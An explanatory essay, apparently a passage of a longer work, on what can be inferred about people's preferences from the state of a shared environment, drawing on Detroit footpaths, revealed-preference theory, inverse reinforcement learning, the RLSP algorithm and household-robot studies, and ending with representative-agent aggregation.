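# Whose preferences does a shared, contested environment encode?

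## What does it mean to say that an environment encodes preferences?

People change the places and institutions they live in. They arrange furniture, wear paths across grass, and pass and repeal tax laws. Since they mostly do such things for a reason, someone who sees only the result can often guess the reason. Economists and town planners have long made such guesses, but the idea is newer in artificial intelligence. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that a place where people have been acting is "already optimized for what humans want", so an unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that somebody cares about the vase. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of shoes lined up at an entrance, which someone must have put in order.

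Both examples involve one person, or a household that agrees. Most environments have many makers, who want different things and have unequal means of getting them. What we can learn about preferences from the state of such an environment, meaning how it is at one moment, depends partly on what "encodes" means. People use the word for several quite different claims.

### Footpaths in Detroit

Detroit's population fell from a peak of 1.9 million to about 670,000 by 2016, according to the University of Michigan, leaving some 23 square miles of vacant land that the remaining residents walk across. In *Detroit's lines of desire*, Foster and Newell (2019) combined overhead imagery with site visits and interviews, and mapped more than 5,680 informal footpaths totalling over 150 miles. Planners call such paths desire lines, on the theory that they run where people want to go rather than where the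 streets take them. Newell told Bridge Michigan, a local news outlet, that the paths are "the neighborhoods expressing their desire for how the land should be used". Donna Givens, who ran a development group in one of the neighbourhoods studied, called the work patronising. She said that when she talks to people about vacancy, they speak of lost housing, economic value and safety, not footpaths.

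Newell and Givens can disagree about the same tracks because they are inferring a cause from its effect. A wish to reach the bus stop helps to produce a path, and the observer sees the path and infers the wish. She wants to know the probability of the wish given the path, but she can more easily estimate the probability of the path given the wish. To get from one to the other, she also needs to estimate how common the wish was to begin with and how often such paths appear without it.

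In Detroit, shortcuts could appear even if people didn't much like them. A quarter of residents own no car, and the study covered the years around the city's 2013 bankruptcy, when its sidewalks were at their worst. Candace McGlown, walking her niece home through the east side, described shortcuts as a necessity, telling Bridge Michigan that "you need to make a lot of shortcuts".

Vanished paths are no easier to interpret. Between 2010 and 2016 the city lost 758 of them and gained 99, and on the Lower Eastside their total length fell by 70 percent. Foster and Newell found that the loss was associated with changes in who owned the land, how the owners managed it and how many people still lived nearby, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people there had stopped wanting to walk. New owners fenced off some paths, and weeds closed others, including one that McGlown had used to reach a corner store.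 In 2013 the city sold about 2,000 vacant lots at bargain prices to a developer, who planted a tree farm, and some of the paths on those lots disappeared.

### Four causes of a state

The state of an environment therefore depends not only on what people want but also on what they believe, what they can do, and what happened earlier, including by chance.

A resident who has not heard that the city repaired her sidewalk may keep crossing the lot, so her track reflects a false belief as much as a preference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from their moves in a simple grid-shaped world. A few observed moves often fitted several sets of preferences. Human volunteers who judged the same moves also gave a range of explanations, so the ambiguity came from the evidence and not from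 a weakness in the program.

People's ability to act on their preferences depends on money, rules, physical barriers and power over others. A developer who can buy 2,000 lots changes a district more than a pedestrian who wants her path just as badly. An observer can't tell from the resulting landscape alone whether someone had more influence because they wanted something more or because they had more means to get it.

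History is the least obvious of the four, and trails illustrate it well. In *Modelling the Evolution of Human Trail Systems*, Helbing, Keltsch and Molnár simulated the tracks that pedestrians had worn across a green area on a university campus in Stuttgart. In their model, each footstep makes the ground more comfortable to walk on, up to a limit, while regrowing plants slowly undo the wear. Walkers average two directions, one toward their destination and one toward nearby trails. At first everyone walks straight to their destination. The trails that get more use then become more attractive and are used even more, while the neglected ones grow over. The network that survives is a compromise between direct routes and the shortest set of paths that joins all the entrances. Part of it can lie where no walker would have gone on fresh grass, and people follow it because earlier walkers did.

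If an analyst leaves one of these causes out of a model, it can still affect the model's estimate of preferences. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on how travellers pick routes, that congestion, missing alternatives and errors of observation can all be absorbed into the estimate of what travellers want. The model may then reproduce the observed trips very well but fail to predict what people would do after a new toll or a road closure, so a good fit to an observed state is weak evidence that the analyst has found the preferences behind it.

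### Preference, utility and choice

A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another, all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls it a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to someone and always compares one thing with another. A walker may like the sidewalk because it is easier on her shoes and the vacant lot because it is quicker, but her preference is the route she ranks higher after weighing everything.

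A utility function turns such a ranking into numbers. It gives outcome A a higher number than outcome B exactly when the person prefers A to B:

u(A) > u(B) if and only if A ≻ B.

A utility function can use any numbers that put outcomes in the person's order of preference. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 1, 50, 51 represent the same ranking of three outcomes, so the size of a gap has no meaning, and neither does a comparison between one person's numbers and another's. The function can exist only if the person's ranking covers every pair of outcomes and has no cycles. Machine-learning researchers usually say "reward" where economists say "utility". Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and treat the two words as names for the same thing.

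In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from their choices, an approach economists now call revealed preference. Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves of bread cost $2, and a shopper spends $10 on two apples and four loaves. She could have bought four apples and two loaves for $8, so she has revealed a preference for the basket with more bread. The next week, the prices swap. If she now spends $10 on four apples and two loaves, when her old basket would have cost $8, she has revealed the opposite preference. No utility function is consistent with both purchases unless it is flat, meaning that she doesn't care what she buys.

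The general condition rules out longer circles as well. Basket x is revealed preferred to basket y if the shopper bought x when she could have afforded y, or if a chain of such purchases leads from x to y. The generalised axiom of revealed preference requires that, in either case, she never bought y at prices where x was strictly cheaper. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, set out Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem that a finite record of prices and purchases satisfies this axiom if and only if it fits some utility function under which the shopper would always like some slightly different basket better. The theorem provides a test of consistency, but it does not pick out a single utility function, because several can fit the same record.

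The test also requires prices, because an observer who sees only the shopper's full basket cannot tell what else she could have afforded. Someone looking at a footpath or a tidy hallway usually doesn't know the alternatives either. Jeon and colleagues treat the state of a room as a choice from an unrecorded set of options, and they acknowledge that a robot that guesses the set wrongly may draw the wrong conclusion about what people want.

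The presence of other people also makes it harder to infer preferences from choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it had there also been an orange. She is being polite, but her choices look inconsistent because adding an option she doesn't choose changes what she does choose. To make sense of them, an observer must treat "an apple" and "the last apple" as different options, which requires knowledge of manners that no list of her choices supplies.

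Some economists hold that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice. Others, whom philosophers call mentalists, think preferences are mental states that produce choices only in combination with beliefs. The mentalist view suits this question better. If preferences were only patterns in choice, there would be little difference between what Detroit's walkers want and what they do, and little left of the dispute between Newell and Givens.

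### Sequences of choices, and several choosers

A shortcut is a series of choices, each of which changes the next. The standard description of such a series is a Markov decision process. It lists the states a person can be in, the actions open to her in each, the probability that a given action leads to a given next state, and the reward for each step. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) For someone walking home, the state is the corner where she stands, the actions are the streets and lots leading off it, and the reward might subtract a little for every minute and more for every unlit stretch. The model assumes that she acts so as to make the expected value of

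r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …

as large as possible, where r₀ is the reward of the first step, r₁ that of the second, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The size of the numbers now matters, because she has to trade an unpleasant stretch at once against time saved later.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward that would explain given behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning searches for good behaviour given a reward. In the largest published application Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

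Such a search faces an identification problem, because even unlimited data generally cannot single out one reward function. Suppose we pay the walker a bonus for reaching each corner and charge her the same bonus, suitably discounted, for leaving it. The payments and charges cancel along every route, except for an amount that depends only on where she started, so she walks exactly as before although her reward function has changed. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that behaviour alone determines a reward only up to an adjustment of this kind.

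That ambiguity does little harm while the surroundings stay the same. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) identifies a more damaging ambiguity. A woman who takes the long way home may enjoy the walk, or she may be bad at finding routes. An observer who does not know how well she plans cannot uniquely separate her goal from her way of pursuing it, however much of her behaviour they see. Favouring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, so the observer has to assume something about what counts as a mistake.

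When several people are involved, their behaviour is in equilibrium if no one can do better by changing only their own. If everyone drives on the right, for example, no driver gains by switching to the left, though it would work just as well if everyone drove on the left. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change would benefit one person without harming another. If two flatmates each hold the fruit the other would rather have, the outcome is inefficient, and swapping would make it efficient. Giving both pieces to one flatmate would also be efficient if she wants both, so we can't judge whether an outcome is fair by whether it is efficient.

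### Three readings of "encodes"

The mildest claim is that the state of an environment is evidence about individuals' preferences. Newell made this claim when he said that the Detroit paths document "where residents vote with their feet". Such a claim can hold for some walkers and not others, and its strength depends on how well the observer knows the other causes of that state.

A bolder claim is that the state expresses a preference of the group. Newell's remark about "the neighborhoods expressing their desire" makes this claim, and Givens's objection applies to it. She denied, in effect, that crossing the lots represents what the neighbourhood cares about, though not that people cross them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a collective may hold preferences, but it also reports the mentalist view that institutions, like machines and plants, have no states of mind and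 only behave in ways that observers can interpret as choice. A combined ranking is easy to construct if members of a group never rank two options in opposite ways. If they do, there are several methods, including adding up values and counting majorities, but none is plausible for every purpose.

On the most ambitious reading, the state shows what people ought to be taken to want, so that a planner or a machine may act on it for their good. Newell's sentence ends with this reading, in its claim about how the land "should be used". But people choose under pressure, in ignorance and by habit, so many economists and philosophers first correct the preferences by asking what a person would choose if she were calm and well informed and made no errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that such a corrected preference always exists.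 They cite an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while others, offered a choice between a mug and money, valued it at $3.12. The two figures look inconsistent, but the data don't show whether the higher one is too high or the lower one too low. Infante and colleagues accept calling a choice a mistake where an independent standard exists, as when a household overpays for identical electricity. Footpaths seem closer to the mugs. We don't know what a resident would choose if she had a car, a sound sidewalk and neighbours in the empty houses, and it may well not be a better footpath.

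Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose interviews showed that every walker prefers the shortcut to the sidewalk as it stands. That would not show what the neighbourhood prefers, since the neighbourhood also includes the man who fenced his lot. A planner also cannot infer what is good for people from what they choose, because they often choose out of concern for others or loyalty to a custom. Nor would a city's decision to keep the paths open show that residents prefer to walk. The city might do it out of fairness to residents without cars, while believing that most of them would rather ride.

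## How can a machine infer one person's preferences from the state that person left behind?

The claim that a state is evidence of someone's preferences is easiest to examine when only one person made the state. Shah and colleagues designed an algorithm for that case in 2019, called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot has never watched Alice do anything, so it has to work out whether she would mind a broken vase from the room as she left it, with the vase intact.

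A machine can infer a person's preferences by considering which features of the state took effort to produce or preserve. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, point out that keeping a vase whole takes some care, and that Alice would be unlikely to take that care unless she valued whole vases. Dust gathers on the vase whether or not she wants it to, so a dusty vase isn't evidence that she likes dust.

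### From a room to a reward function

RLSP describes Alice's room as a Markov decision process and assumes that the robot knows everything about it except her reward. It also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

r(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

Each feature f measures something about the state s, such as the number of broken vases, and its weight θ is how much Alice likes or dislikes it. The programmer chooses the features, and the algorithm infers the weights.

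To find them it needs a model of how Alice turns her wishes into actions. If the model made her a perfect planner, one clumsy step could rule out the correct weights. RLSP treats her instead as Boltzmann-rational, which means that she usually takes the better action but sometimes takes a worse one, and that she makes cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. Her probability of taking action a in state s is

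π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)),

where Q(s, a) is roughly the total reward she can expect once she has taken a, and the sum runs over every action b open to her. If two actions are equally good, she takes each half the time. If one is better by 5 units, she takes it 99.3 percent of the time.

With this model the robot can calculate how probable any particular past would be for a given set of weights, by multiplying the probabilities of Alice's actions and of the room's responses to them. It doesn't know which past really happened. So it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that would have ended in the state it sees, s₀:

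p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ), over all pasts of T steps that end in s₀.

T is how long the robot assumes Alice has been acting. The algorithm looks for the weights θ that maximize this sum.

### The vase in numbers

Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, and each time she could walk through the spot where the vase stands or step around it. If she doesn't care about the vase and both routes are the same length, she is equally likely to take either. The vase stays intact only if she steps around it all ten times, which has probability 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

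If Alice cares about the vase, she will almost always leave it intact. If stepping around it is worth 5 units to her, the probability that she does so on all ten crossings is about 0.94, and at 10 units it is above 0.999. So an intact vase is about a thousand times as likely if she cares as if she doesn't. A robot that initially put the probability that she cares at 1 percent should now put it at about 91 percent.

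Much of this strength comes from the assumption that an indifferent Alice would be so likely to hit the vase. If she hit it on only one crossing in a hundred, it would survive ten crossings about 90 percent of the time, and finding it whole would be hardly any evidence that she cared.

RLSP searches a range of possible weights by gradient ascent, changing them a little at a time in whichever direction raises the probability of the observed state. Let c be the advantage Alice sees in stepping around the vase. At c = 0 the model predicts five detours in ten crossings, but the intact vase required ten. The difference of five is the slope of the logarithm of the probability, and because it is positive, the algorithm raises c. At c = 5 the model predicts 9.93 detours, and the slope has fallen to 0.07. The slope never reaches zero, so c would rise for ever if nothing held it back. Shah and colleagues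 add a bell-shaped prior that favours weights near zero. In this example, with a prior standard deviation of one unit, c would stop rising at about 1.6.

In a more complex room, many different pasts can lead to the same state. RLSP averages this kind of slope over all of them, giving more weight to pasts that are more probable given the observed state and the current guess at θ. It uses dynamic programming, which reuses calculations that different pasts share, so it doesn't need to list the pasts one by one.

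### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tried RLSP in five simulated grid worlds, each with a gap in the robot's instructions. The robot added its inferred weights to the reward in its instructions and acted on the total. They compared this robot with three simpler ones. One followed its instructions literally, and another paid a penalty for any change to the room's initial features. The third used relative reachability, a method that penalises an action for making states unreachable that would have stayed reachable had the robot done nothing.

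| Test | Literal instructions | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple picking | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, with the train in the instructions | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
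| Batteries, with the train left out | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that was penalized for every change broke the train immediately, because a broken train stops changing position. The robot using RLSP left the train running. It placed no value on the train's position because Alice's preferences did not help explain it.

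In the apple world, the robot had no instructions. It saw two apples in a basket that had been empty, inferred that Alice wanted apples in baskets, and went on picking. Neither penalty method could do this, because both only discourage action.

In the battery world, a train stops unless someone gives it a new battery every ten steps. One of the two batteries is gone, and the train is still running. RLSP inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because either preference would explain the missing battery almost equally well. The robot then correctly delivered the remaining battery, even though half of what RLSP had inferred about her was wrong. In the vase world, RLSP likewise inferred that she slightly liked carpets, because most routes to her door cross one. Good behaviour in a test world is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm has found the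 person's actual preferences.

RLSP failed when the vase stood far from any sensible route between Alice's starting corner and her goal. She would have left the vase alone whether or not she cared about it, so its survival was no evidence of her preferences. The algorithm gave the vase a weight near zero, and the robot, whose route went past it, broke it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started. If she could have started anywhere, some of her possible routes ran through the vase, so its survival counted as evidence and the robot went around it. Shah and colleagues note that uncertainty can improve the results. The improvement looks fortunate, though, since it depends on routes that Alice never took.

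The robot can also be wrong about T. If it assumes that Alice has taken only a step or two, those steps could have served many goals, and it learns little about any of them. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to leave alone, because a vase that has stayed intact for a hundred steps seems to matter even more to her. But it underestimates what she was working towards. If she collected only two apples in a hundred steps, she seems hardly to want apples. In the battery world, the only explanation left under the long horizon was the strange one that Alice had waited until the 98th step to give the train a battery. In these tests, a wrong horizon at worst left the robot following its original instructions, but Shah and colleagues suspect that the error could do more harm in a real household, where plans last months.

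A reward inferred from a state also tends to favour keeping that state unchanged. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a messy room. RLSP would infer no preference for tidiness from it, so the inferred reward would conflict with an instruction to clean. In their experiments, they added the inferred reward to the reward for the instructed task, but they thought that a robot should ideally detect the conflict and ask Alice.

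### Running the past backwards

RLSP needs a complete list of possible states, which nobody can write for a real house. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduces Deep RLSP, which replaces the list with neural networks. Deep RLSP works backwards from the observed state for several steps. At each step, one network predicts the previous action and another predicts the state before it. The program then runs forwards from the earliest predicted state, choosing actions according to its current estimate of the reward. It compares the features in the backward runs with those in the forward runs and uses the difference to adjust the reward weights. Suppose the observed state contains a whole vase, but the current estimate is that the user likes broken ones. The forward runs will contain broken vases, while the backward runs, which have to end with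 the whole vase, will not. The algorithm then raises the value of whole vases.

Another network learns the features, so nobody has to write them by hand, but the reward must still be a weighted sum of them. Lindner and colleagues kept this restriction because a single state contains too little information to learn a reward function from scratch. An unrestricted network might learn to reward only the exact state observed.

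They tested the method on bodies in a physics simulator. In one test, they took snapshots of a two-legged "cheetah" that another program had trained to run backwards, and which scored 13,361 points. Using one snapshot, Deep RLSP learned a reward that led to a score of 5,730. A much cruder method, which only tried to keep the body's features similar to those in the snapshot, scored 12,443. A snapshot of a running body already shows that it is running, so there was no need to reconstruct its past. The cruder method did badly elsewhere. It scored 6 points out of 1,000 at balancing a pole, where Deep RLSP scored 303, and it failed in several of the grid worlds. Only Deep RLSP could learn from one snapshot to balance the cheetah on its front leg in roughly the original manner.

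Unlike a photograph, these snapshots recorded how fast each joint was moving. A trained program had produced them while pursuing a known reward, so the experiments tested whether the method could infer a competent optimiser's reward from the snapshots. They did not test whether people leave their rooms as such an optimiser would. Lindner and colleagues mention Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. Nobody could tell from the mess how tidy he would like the room to be, or whether he has grown used to it.

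### Household scenes since 2025

More recent household robots mostly rely on several observations and on a language model's general knowledge. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) asked 72 online workers to arrange household objects in simulated pantries, fridges, bathroom cabinets, dressers and display shelves. Each person worked alone and arranged six sets of objects. The researchers then removed some of the objects and tested whether several programs could return them to where that person had put them.

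A program given only the partly filled scene chose the right place 37 percent of the time, and 31 percent in a kind of environment that wasn't in its training. The best program, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 and was also given the same person's earlier arrangements, was right 59 percent of the time. The gap reflects both the earlier arrangements and GPT-4's extensive knowledge of where people keep things. Another GPT-4 program, which used one earlier arrangement but not the current scene, reached 44 percent. It did no better than the scene-only program in crowded scenes, which suggests that a single state is more useful when it contains more.

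Some of the remaining error may come from users' own inconsistency. The same user might put the peanut butter on different shelves in different arrangements. Ramachandruni and Chernova showed human raters the earlier arrangements and asked which program had matched the user's preferences. Some raters who answered "none" explained that they could not tell what the preferences were.

Other researchers give the machine more help. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a language model reads a record of a user's past behaviour and a description of the scene, then picks the relevant preference from a list the researchers supply. This is easier than RLSP's task, provided the right preference is on the list. *ADAPT* (2025) trains household agents to ask questions, after finding that earlier language-model agents asked too few and paid too little attention to the answers. Shah and Krasheninnikov wanted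 something similar for the messy room.

### What Alice believed

Even when only one person shaped an environment, inferring their preferences from its state depends on what they believed, as it did for the Detroit resident who had not heard about her repaired sidewalk. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, the philosopher Hausman (2000) argued that economists should give up the notion of revealed preference altogether. He argued that they had mistaken a reasonable concern about testing their theories for a duty to avoid mentioning mental states.

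RLSP does not model false beliefs. It calculates Alice's expectations from the true rules of the room, so it assumes that she knows what each of her actions will do. Suppose she steps around the vase because she thinks it is an antique, when it is a cheap copy that she would happily throw out. The robot sees the same room it would see if she were right, and learns to protect the copy. Conversely, Alice might love the vase but break it because she crossed the room in the dark.

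One reply is that people often do know the relevant facts. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, notes that economic models of shopping usually assume shoppers know them, and when they do, their choices are good evidence of their preferences. A bolder reply, which Beck attributes to the philosopher Johanna Thoma, is to defend the view that preferences are only patterns in choice. Choices are economists' main evidence, and on this view economists can identify preferences without settling any questions about psychology. Beck answers that making the inference safer doesn't help much if the result can't predict or explain what people do. He adds that economists can avoid settling these questions anyway, by treating a preference as whatever mental state plays a certain role in producing choices.

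Beck's argument is stronger in the case of robots. The robot needs to infer what Alice would mind in situations she has never faced, including finding out that the vase is a copy. It can't do that from a pattern in her past steps without some account of what she believed when she took them.

### Manners and commitments

The economist Amartya Sen raised a different difficulty in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his remark that choice "may reflect a compromise among a variety of considerations", and the chooser's own welfare may be only one of them. Sen was especially interested in commitment, by which he meant acting on a concern that can lead a person away from what is best for her.

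Norms produce similar gaps. In an example much like one Sen made famous, a dinner guest named Erna takes an apple when there is also an orange, but politely goes without when the apple is the last fruit. Her choices break the weak axiom of revealed preference. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that, under this axiom, someone who chooses one option when another is available should not choose the second on another occasion when the first is available. Erna can take the apple or go without on both occasions, yet she chooses differently each time.

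Suzumura (2008) shows formally that choices made under an external norm can pass a suitably modified consistency test, but the observer has to know the norm before applying the test.

A household robot would need the same knowledge. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes household arrangement by four considerations: where an object fits, how easily its user can reach it, what it goes with, and where other people would expect to find it. The last is partly a courtesy to others. If Alice keeps the pans in the top cabinet because her visitors look for them there, their location is poor evidence of where she would keep them if nobody else used her kitchen.

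Sen's cases are less of a problem if a preference is a ranking of outcomes all things considered. In that sense Erna does prefer to leave the last apple when she is in company, because the ranking takes politeness into account. But the robot can't conclude that she dislikes apples, or that she is better off without one. If it finds her alone with the bowl, it should offer her the apple.

### Goals and mistakes

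Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the problem is more fundamental than missing facts about beliefs or manners. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p, the planner, is the process, including any biases, that turns a reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R). Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. The one-line proof defines a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward.

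Several pairs of preferences and ways of choosing actions could explain Alice's ten detours. She could value the vase and plan well. She could long to smash it but always pick the worst available action by her own standards. Or she could want nothing and simply walk that way. Each pair predicts the same steps in every room she might enter, so watching her in more rooms would not show which one is right.

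An observer can't rely on simplicity to rule out the second and third stories, even if they seem far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the pair of planner and reward. By that measure, the woman who always does the opposite of what she wants is almost as simple as the woman who plans well, because adding two minus signs to the program turns one into the other. A planner that grabs the most immediate reward, together with a reward for doing whatever the person does, is close to the simplest pair possible.

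They argue that a realistic description of a human being is much longer. It would have to include, for instance, how much the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods in one experiment, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This claim about length is a conjecture, which they support with examples, and the whole argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, a notion nobody has defined precisely. If the argument is right, then whatever the robot does, some reward function it can't rule out would make its conduct at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

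RLSP avoids this ambiguity by fixing the planner in advance. It assumes that Alice is Boltzmann-rational, which makes it very unlikely that she wants to smash the vase but keeps failing. Without this assumption, observing the room could not rule out that possibility.

Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". People constantly judge one another's aims and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what counts as a mistake. A machine given a few of these assumptions might learn the rest from data. The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that the result matters much in practice. He pointed to a game that Garry Kasparov won against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, and said it would be ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov had been trying to lose and won by mistake.

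Armstrong replied in a later post, *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*, that he had tried to lose at chess to his young daughter and failed. Anyone who knows the setting can tell the two cases apart, though not from the moves alone. He described versions of both to GPT-3, an early language model, and it gave sensible answers about what Kasparov wanted in each. He concluded that such models have learned people's assumptions about motives from human writing and can supply them to a machine that needs them.

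A few prompts are weak evidence, but the household results support the same conclusion. All three GPT-4 programs that Ramachandruni and Chernova tested did better than every program trained on their data, although GPT-4 had not been trained on any of it. Borrowed assumptions may be wrong about Alice, because they describe people in general and she may be unusual. They also come from particular people. One reader who repeated Armstrong's prompts got the same sensible answers from a version of the model that OpenAI had trained on human feedback, but the original version gave varied and unhelpful ones. The reader pointed out that OpenAI could have chosen other people to give the feedback, or given them other instructions.

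### More than one Alice, or none

People are good at the kind of inference that RLSP makes. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 volunteers small rooms, each containing a pile of cookie crumbs, and asked which door the person who dropped them had used and which corner they were heading for. A model that summed over possible paths, much as RLSP does, matched the volunteers' answers closely, with a correlation of 0.94. In another experiment there were two piles, and volunteers had to judge whether one person or two had been in the room. The correlation fell to 0.76, with a wide margin of error, even though the people in these rooms had not got in each other's way. Volunteers and model disagreed most where one explanation was only somewhat better than the other.

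Shah and colleagues suggested modelling an environment shaped by several people as the work of "multiple humans with different goals" who share some background preferences, such as keeping vases whole. The robot could then separate what everyone wants left alone from the tasks that each person happened to be doing. This depends on people sharing those background preferences, and in a contested environment they may disagree about them. Lindner and colleagues were more cautious, writing that in any realistic environment many people act at once and limit what the others can do, and that this would probably require new algorithms.

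Some household research removes disagreement between people before the learning starts. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) uses simulated homes in which different annotators often accepted different places for the same object. It combines their answers into "a single consistent user", who prefers whichever kind of place the annotators accepted most often. For example, the pan belongs in the top cabinet, so a robot that puts it elsewhere is marked wrong, even if some annotators accepted that place.

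Shah and colleagues also note that people value some things nobody made, such as oxygen in the atmosphere. It was there before us, and the air remains breathable despite what people do. RLSP can infer only preferences that help explain what Alice did, so it would not infer that she wants breathable air. Shah and colleagues think this matters little for a household robot but could become important for more capable systems.

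## Can a group be treated as one person with one set of preferences?

A robot that finds the pan in the top cabinet may not know which member of the household put it there. The simplest approach is to treat the household as one person. Economists do the same on a larger scale when they explain what a country buys or saves as the choices of a representative agent, an imaginary person whose preferences would explain the group's behavior. The example of two people sharing a thermostat shows what this shortcut gets right and what it loses.

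### Two flatmates and a thermostat

Mira and Tom share a flat whose thermostat reads 21 degrees. Suppose each of them has an ideal temperature and a loss that grows with the square of the distance from it, so that being two degrees off is four times as bad as being one degree off. Suppose also that they choose the temperature t that minimises the weighted total

w(t − m)² + (1 − w)(t − n)².

Here m is Mira's ideal and n is Tom's. The number w is Mira's bargaining weight, which measures her power by how much her losses count in the joint decision, and Tom's weight is whatever is left over from 1. The total is smallest at

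t = wm + (1 − w)n,

which is the weighted mean of the two ideals.

If Mira likes 18 degrees, Tom likes 24 and they count equally, the thermostat reads 21. It also reads 21 if Mira likes 18, Tom likes 22 and Tom's weight is 3/4. With the right weights, a reading of 21 is consistent with any ideal below 21 for Mira and any ideal above 21 for Tom.

A method designed for one person, such as RLSP, would report someone who loves 21 degrees. That is a perfectly good description of what the pair will choose while both live there. The weighted total equals

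(t − 21)² + w(1 − w)(m − n)²,

and the second term does not depend on t, so the pair ranks all temperatures just as a single lover of 21 degrees would. If the thermostat broke and offered only 19 or 22, both the pair and the imaginary person would take 22.

The second term still matters to Mira and Tom, because it measures what they lose by sharing one setting. It is 9 in the flat with ideals of 18 and 24, and 3 in the other. Someone whose ideal is 21 degrees loses nothing and would never pay for a second thermostat, but Mira and Tom might. The single-person prediction also fails once one of them leaves. If Tom moves out, Mira turns the heating down to 18. If Mira moves out instead, Tom turns it up to 24 in the first flat or 22 in the second. Economists who try to recover bargaining weights in real households likewise need evidence about each member separately.

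The squared losses were an assumption too. Suppose instead that each flatmate's loss grows in proportion to the distance from their preferred temperature. With equal weights, every temperature between 18 and 24 then gives the same total loss, so nothing singles out 21. With unequal weights, the more powerful flatmate gets exactly the temperature they like, so a reading of 21 means that someone actually prefers 21.

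### Groups that no single person resembles

Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, asked how often a group behaves like one of its own members. They took people who differ in some trait a, such as patience or caution about risk, and added up their utilities with weights. They then looked for a single person, with some value of the same trait, whose utility would equal the sum. For things people share, such as the temperature of a flat, such a person exists for every mix of members only if each utility has the form

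V(x; a) = h(a)f(x) + g(x),

where the trait does nothing except scale one fixed function of the outcome x. Jackson and Yariv list losses around an ideal point among the cases that fail. The thermostat gets through because −(t − a)² equals 2at − t² − a², and the last term affects no choice. Losses that grew with the fourth power of the distance would not get through. For goods that people consume separately, the condition is harsher still, since utility has to rise in a straight line with the amount consumed. That excludes the ordinary assumption that another dollar matters less to someone who already has a lot.

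People who each keep to their plans can form a group that doesn't, if some are more patient than others. Suppose each year of delay halves a reward's value to Mira but cuts it by only a tenth for Tom, and they share all rewards and count equally. Together they value next year's reward at 0.7 of today's, so they take $10 now over $12 next year. But they value a reward eleven years away at about 0.9 of one ten years away, because Mira places almost no value on either, which leaves their joint valuation close to Tom's. So they plan to wait for $12 in year eleven rather than take $10 in year ten, but when year ten arrives, they take the $10. Mira alone would always take the early money, and Tom alone would always wait. An observer who treated them as one person would wrongly infer weak will. Jackson and Yariv showed in 2015 that when people differ in patience, no weighted sum of their preferences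 stays consistent over time.

A representative agent can match every choice a group makes and still misrepresent what is good for its members. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, describes an example that Michael Jerison constructed in 1984. Two people receive fixed shares of a total income, and their combined purchases are exactly those of one imaginary shopper, the representative agent. The shopper prefers what she buys in situation a to what she buys in situation b, but both real people prefer situation b, so a planner who relied on her preferences would choose the situation they both like less.

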